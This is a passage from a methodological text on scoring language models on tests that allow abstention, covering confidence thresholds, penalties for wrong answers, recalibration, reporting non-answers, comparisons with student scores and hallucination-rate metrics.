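Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model didn't have to judge its own knowledge. A model that follows the rule gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so misjudging their own knowledge can't be their only problem.

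Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. So a model can apply a threshold to a probability in the prompt without applying it to its own answers.

None of these models is a frontier model, and the largest Moon tested had 32 billion parameters. On 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none of the four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas frontier models generally did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Failing to adjust at all may therefore be a weakness of smaller models, while frontier models adjust too little.

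### Stated penalties on multiple-choice tests

In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) tested models on 515 problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. The exam penalizes wrong answers, but GPT-4's score fell when the prompt described the marking scheme. The researchers therefore used a rule outside the model to decide when to skip a problem. They sampled several replies to each problem, treated the share that agreed on an option as the confidence in that option, and skipped the problem if that share was below a threshold tuned on other problems.

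*mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a newer JEE test, used the same method with much stronger models. It counted GPT-5's answer to an item with one correct option only if that answer appeared in at least 35% of the samples. GPT-5's score stayed fairly stable as the threshold varied, while the score of the open model InternVL3-78B fluctuated sharply.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) examined how models decide whether to answer or refuse on three four-option tests: MedQA (medical licensing questions), MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt stated the points for right and wrong answers and let the model refuse by replying N, which scored zero. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Under this rule, six models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA.

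The same models refused 93% to 99% of the time when Wu and colleagues offered them a gamble with the same payoffs but no question to solve. They could evidently work out that a bet was bad, but they rarely did so while also solving a problem. Models sometimes weighed the risks but got the comparison wrong. In one reply, a model was 95% confident and faced an 8-point penalty. At that confidence, answering would have earned an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, but the model reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

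Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate prompts. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence in the answer, then decided whether to submit it. These are the average scores of the six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 8:

| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
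| Rule stated, three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the rule raised scores a little, and splitting the task into separate prompts raised them much more. Listing the same steps in a single prompt brought no consistent gain. Even with separate prompts, the average score on MedQA and GPQA was lower than a model would have got by refusing every question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on GPQA, scoring −1.68 without the rule, −1.41 with it and −0.23 with the task split. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

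The models also refused some questions when guessing would have scored better on average. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, even a random guess among four options gains a quarter of a point on average. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to refuse under such a rule.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty on the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond and two other tests. Kim and Jung likewise found that the size of the penalty barely affected forced choices on lists with no right answer.

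The prompts may have contributed to this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues told the models to give their "best answer" in the same prompt that allowed them to abstain. They also stated only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold. But a second version of the prompt, which told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

### "Unknown" as an extra option

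Adding an "Unknown" option can lead models to abstain even without any mention of points. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added this option to questions given to three models. On true-or-false logic questions, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On four-option questions from other tests, they chose it only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time, and accuracy changed little.

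On the logic questions, the models chose unrelated words such as "Triangular" almost as often as "Unknown". One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. As further evidence, they report that when they removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right.

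That is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing on true-or-false questions gets 50% right. Corrected for chance, 66% means that the models solved about a third of these questions and guessed on the rest. These logic sets also originally include conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute, so a model that chooses "Unknown" may be giving a wrong answer about the logic instead of abstaining. The models' explanations fit this reading, since they attributed at least 94.6% of these choices to the question being unanswerable, not to the models' own limits.

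The small effect on four-option questions is the more relevant result for someone scoring a four- or five-option test. Wording could still matter there, because adding an option is only one way to offer abstention.

### Running the check

A tester can separate the effect of the wording from that of the threshold by varying both on the same items:

1. Choose items of mixed difficulty. A model that is almost certain of every answer should answer everything even at 90%, so an easy test can't show whether it follows the threshold.
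2. Tell the model never to abstain, and record an answer and a confidence for every item.
3. State the rule at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Run each threshold once with the rule alone and once with a line that names the permitted abstention, such as "Reply with one letter, or with ABSTAIN". Keep the order of the options fixed.
4. Run the abstention line without any rule, to see how much it does by itself.
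5. Repeat at least one condition unchanged, to see how often decisions vary by chance.
6. Compare coverage across the thresholds, and count the items that the model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one.
7. Apply each threshold to the recorded confidence, and compare the result with the model's own decisions.

The repeat in step 5 matters most when the model samples its replies at random. When Moon sampled five replies per question from OLMo 3, the model gave five answers or five no-answer replies on only 45% of the questions. A tester who found reversals on a fifth of the questions would need to know whether repeating the same prompt produces as many.

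Suppose the check gives these coverage figures for an invented model on a five-option test:

| How the decision was made | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% | $t$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, with the rule alone | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| By the model, with the abstention line | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| By applying the threshold to its confidence | 80% | 60% | 40% |

With the abstention line, the model answers about 60% of the items at all three thresholds, so it isn't following the rule. A tester who ran only the 75% threshold would wrongly conclude that it is, because the 60% it answers there is exactly as many as its confidence would justify.

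Testing a second wording of the rule also helps, because wording can change how often a model abstains. Moon found average abstention rates of 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the 75% threshold, and 9% when the prompt asked for brief replies. Training a model to follow thresholds didn't remove this sensitivity. After Moon trained OLMo 3 with the rule stated at 50% and 90%, the model answered only 1% of questions at a 75% threshold, but 93% to 94% when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

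### Applying the threshold outside the model

The comparison in step 7 uses the answers from the run in which the model never abstains. A program submits each answer if the model's confidence in it is above $t$ and records an abstention otherwise. Raising $t$ therefore never increases coverage, and the same run can be used for every threshold.

A tester can measure the model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage, looking up the probability of the chosen letter, or counting how many sampled replies agree. Moon asked the model in a new conversation whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Wu and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate in a separate prompt, and the estimates were more accurate when the prompt showed the model only its answer letter than when it also showed the model's reasoning.

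The raw confidence that models state is often too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the threshold to this stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but all ten still scored lower than they would have by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence was typically about 50 percentage points away from its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, the threshold also improved every score.

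Testers usually correct inaccurate confidence levels by measuring how often the model is right at each level on items with known answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 70% of the time, the program treats 90% as 70%. The tester can divide the items into five parts and recalibrate each part using the other four, so that an item's correct answer isn't used to decide whether to submit the model's answer to that item.

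Moon did this for the 12 checkpoints on the 500 trivia questions and compared the results with the models' own decisions under the abstention line:

| Threshold | Answered by the model's decision | Right among those | Answered by the outside threshold | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold scored clearly higher at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 90% both methods scored within a hundredth of a point of always abstaining, when each abstention earns $t$. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, the outside threshold didn't clearly pick better ones. Its advantage at 50% therefore probably came from answering questions that the models were wrongly declining.

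The main weakness of this method is that the recalibration may not suit new questions. Moon recalibrated on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and applied the result to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if it had never answered. The published score implies that only about 52% of those answers were right. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the program abstained too often, although it still beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50%.

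Recalibration only moves the cutoff, so the ranking of the answers by confidence was the same in both cases. The cutoff was wrong because answers with the same confidence were right less often on PopQA than on TriviaQA. The same could happen to a tester who recalibrates on school exercises and then scores contest problems, or who moves from four options to ten.

Items from the same test avoid that mismatch, but the tester needs enough of them. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, Moon found that recalibrating with 100 labelled questions left the average score below that of always abstaining, while 200 put it slightly above. Even when the cutoff is right, the score reflects both the model and the program. It is a useful benchmark for the model's own decisions, but publishing it as the model's score would credit the model with a rule that the program applied.

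## Reporting the result and comparing it with human scores

Unless the tester publishes the counts and settings behind a score, readers cannot tell whether the model guessed or abstained, or rescore the test under another rule.

### A complete report for one model

Suppose an invented Model C takes a test of 1,000 items. A complete report of its result would have these entries:

| Entry | Model C |
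|---|---|
| Items | 1,000, each with five options |
| Right | 620 |
| Wrong | 230 |
| Abstained | 110 |
| Unparsed | 40 (30 cut off, 10 with no readable option) |
| Prompt | "Explain your reasoning, then end with 'Answer:' and one letter, or with ABSTAIN." |
| Scoring rule | One point for a right answer and nothing otherwise; not stated in the prompt |
| Length limit | 4,000 tokens |
| Replies per item | One; the tester resent requests that failed |

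Abstentions and unparsed replies need separate rows because a reader may want to give credit only for abstentions. The tester should print the prompt word for word, since a single line about abstaining can change coverage completely, as it did in Moon's trivia tests. The tester should also report the length limit, which helps explain the 30 replies that stopped early.

The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, is a good example of how to report technical settings. The firm limits output to 16,384 tokens for models that don't reason before answering, and to the developer's maximum for those that do. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results if persistent failures have affected them. It also warns that a question blocked by every available provider may lower a score slightly.

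A reader can calculate all of the following from Model C's counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 620/1,000 | 62.0% |
| Coverage | (620 + 230)/1,000 | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on answered items | 620/850 | 72.9% |
| Accuracy with chance credit for all non-answers | (620 + 150/5)/1,000 | 65.0% |
| Accuracy if every non-answer had been right | (620 + 150)/1,000 | 77.0% |
| Score with a penalty of 1/4, unparsed replies wrong | (620 − 270/4)/1,000 | 55.25% |
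| Score with a penalty of 1, unparsed replies wrong | (620 − 270)/1,000 | 35.0% |

A reader who wants to give chance credit only to the 110 abstentions gets 64.2%.

### The range that non-answers leave

If Model C had to choose an option for every item, it would score between 62%, from its 620 right answers alone, and 77%, if all 150 non-answers became right answers. The width of this range always equals the share of non-answers, so testing more items won't narrow it. More items would reduce the sampling error, but with 1,000 items that is already only about 3 percentage points either way.

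A model that answers every item and scores 70% could therefore be better or worse than Model C. The likely range for Model C is narrower than 62% to 77%. It can probably rule out some options on the items it skipped, which would put it above the 65% expected from blind guessing. The skipped items were probably also harder than the ones it answered, which would put it below 72.9%.

Accuracy on answered items overstates how well a model would do on the whole test if it skips hard items. Model C would match its 72.9% on the whole test only if it got 109 of the 150 remaining items right. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about twice as accurate on the factual questions it answered when it could abstain as it was when told never to abstain.

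### Comparing two models at equal coverage

Suppose Model D takes the same test, answers every item and gets 660 right. Model D leads Model C by 66% to 62% in accuracy over all items, but Model C leads by 72.9% to 66% on answered items. Neither comparison is fair, because Model C may have skipped the items it was most likely to get wrong, while Model D answered every item.

One solution is to reduce Model D's coverage to 85% by removing its 150 least confident answers. If 45 of those were right, 615 right answers remain out of 850, or 72.4%. Model C's lead shrinks to five answers, which is well within the sampling error.

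This method uses only the order of each model's confidence levels. Giving 95% confidence when 70% would be accurate doesn't lower a model's score, as long as its more confident answers are right more often. If many answers share the confidence level at the cutoff, the tester can remove some of them at random and average the results over several draws.

The other solution is to raise Model C's coverage to 100%. The tester reruns the 110 abstentions with an instruction to choose an option, and the 40 unparsed replies with a higher length limit or a clearer format. If Model C gets 50 of the 150 right, its accuracy is 67%, one point above Model D's. The tester should keep the original 850 answers, since the new instruction could change some of them.

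Comparing the models only on the 850 items that both answered can favor Model C, because its abstentions largely determined which items those are. If Model D got 60 of the 150 skipped items right, it got 600 of the other 850 right, or 70.6%. Model C appears to be ahead on those 850 items, but the comparison leaves out 60 right answers that only Model D gave.

Readers can't do any of this precisely from the published counts alone. Removing 150 of Model D's answers could leave anywhere from 510 to 660 right ones, an accuracy of 60% to 77.6%. Testers should therefore publish a confidence level for each item, or at least the accuracy at several levels of coverage. With accuracy at several levels, readers can also see when one model is better on its most confident half and the other is better on the whole test.

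### Students who leave blanks

Comparing models with people raises the same problem when the two groups follow different rules. The Kangaroo contest in Catalonia penalises wrong answers and encourages students to leave problems blank when they don't know the answer, but Torres-Camps and colleagues told their models to choose one of the five options every time. To rank the models against more than 68,000 students who took the 2024 contest, they gave each student one point for a right answer and a fifth of a point for a blank.

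Suppose a student gets 15 of 30 problems right and 9 wrong, and leaves 6 blank. The adjusted score is 15 + 6/5 = 16.2, or 54%. A model with 16 right answers would rank above this student on right answers alone, but below after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that the student would have guessed blindly on all six blanks and kept the other 24 answers the same. Blind guessing is the more doubtful assumption. If the student could narrow each blank to three options, guessing would earn 2 points on average instead of 1.2, for a total of 17. If the student would have chosen a tempting wrong answer every time, the total would stay at 15. Frary and Cross's experiment suggests that partial knowledge is more common, so adding a fifth of a point per blank is probably slightly too little, which makes the models' ranks slightly too high.

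A blank can also mean that the student ran out of time. A fifth of a point is then a fair estimate of what a last-second guess would have scored, but it doesn't measure what the student could have solved with more time. Cherian and colleagues report that the American contest gives children 75 minutes, but neither study describes a time limit for the models.

Students also get a fifth of a point for each question they leave blank, while models get nothing for a non-answer. This difference probably has little effect on the published ranks, which leave out the models with the worst format failures.

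In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above 99% of the students at each of the five highest levels, but above only 86.7% at the lowest. Its high ranks don't depend much on how blanks are credited, since students near the top leave few blanks, but the crediting matters more in the middle of the ranking. The comparison used 114 problems across eight levels, or about 14 per level, so each problem is worth about 7 percentage points.

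A tester could instead give the models the same rules as the students, including the penalty for wrong answers and the option to leave questions blank. The tester then wouldn't have to guess what students would have done. But models often respond poorly to stated penalties, so a low score could reflect bad decisions about when to answer rather than weak mathematical ability.

#### Different denominators

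Cherian and colleagues compared models with American children on less equal terms. For each problem, they divided the children's right answers by the number of attempts, which presumably leaves out blanks. For the models, they divided by all problems and counted invalid replies as unsolved. The student with 15 right answers and 6 blanks would score 62.5% (15/24) by the first method and 50% (15/30) by the second.

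The children averaged 64.2%. Claude 3 Sonnet, the best model tested on the full set, averaged about 46% over all grades; the 49.7% printed as its average is its score for the two highest grades. For blanks to explain the whole gap, children would have had to leave about 28% of the problems blank. That is unlikely, because the American contest awards points for right answers and, according to Cherian and colleagues, deducts nothing for wrong ones. The children were probably ahead, though by less than in the published figures.

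A model's percentile also depends on which people it is compared with. First and second graders take the same American paper. GPT-4o's score on the 2024 paper put it at the 57th percentile among first graders and the 30th among second graders.

### Omitted answers in item response models

Many educational testers don't rank people by the number of right answers. They use item response models, which estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

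$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The tester has to decide what an omitted answer contributes to the estimate. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 1,000 items have a difficulty of zero. If $p$ is the share of right answers, the estimated ability is then $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For Model C, the three usual treatments give:

| Non-answers count as | Share right | Estimated ability |
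|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62.0% | 0.49 |
| One-fifth right | 65.0% | 0.62 |
| Missing | 72.9% | 0.99 |

A model that answered every item and got 680 right would have an estimated ability of 0.75. It would rank above Model C under the first two treatments and below it under the third.

When items differ in difficulty, treating non-answers as missing has one advantage over calculating accuracy on answered items, which is that the estimate allows for a test-taker having answered easier ones. But it can't allow for a model skipping the particular items it would get wrong, even if other models find them easy, and in that case the estimate is too high.

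How to treat a non-answer therefore depends on its cause. The tester can treat an answer lost to a dropped connection as missing data if the item can't be rerun, but not a reply cut off by the length limit, because cutoffs are more likely on hard problems. Partial credit for abstentions avoids Lord's objection to counting omissions as wrong, but it again assumes that the test-taker would have guessed blindly.

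### Separate figures for accuracy and guessing

Some testers already publish more than accuracy. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe an open-answer test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis runs. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these four groups, then

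$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 to about 39%. The net score alone would also have been misleading. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

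The differences between current models are larger. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% in October, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists that rate among the lowest of all models.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess when the model doesn't know the answer. The rate measures this only roughly, because it counts a wrong date given with high confidence as a guess and a lucky guess as knowledge.

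A model can also have a high hallucination rate when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Those make up about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. A model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on only 2% of questions, but would give no answer or only a partial one on 48%. Someone choosing between the two models needs to know both accuracy and hallucination rate.

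Artificial Analysis also keeps the two figures separate in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The gap between hallucination rates of 59% and 4% therefore amounts to 2.75 points on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

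Reports that compare scores over time should also state which version of the test was used. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, leaving out those that had become too easy, and it warns that scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

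The category "not attempted" can also include technical failures. The grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues published counts empty responses as "not attempted", so a lost reply would lower the hallucination rate just as an "I don't know" would. The firm's retries and manual checks make this less likely.

The formula also leaves out more lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. Model C's rate is 230/(230 + 150), or 60.5%. If all its wrong answers came from uniform guessing among five options, it would also have made about 57 lucky guesses, and would have guessed on about 66% of the items it couldn't solve.
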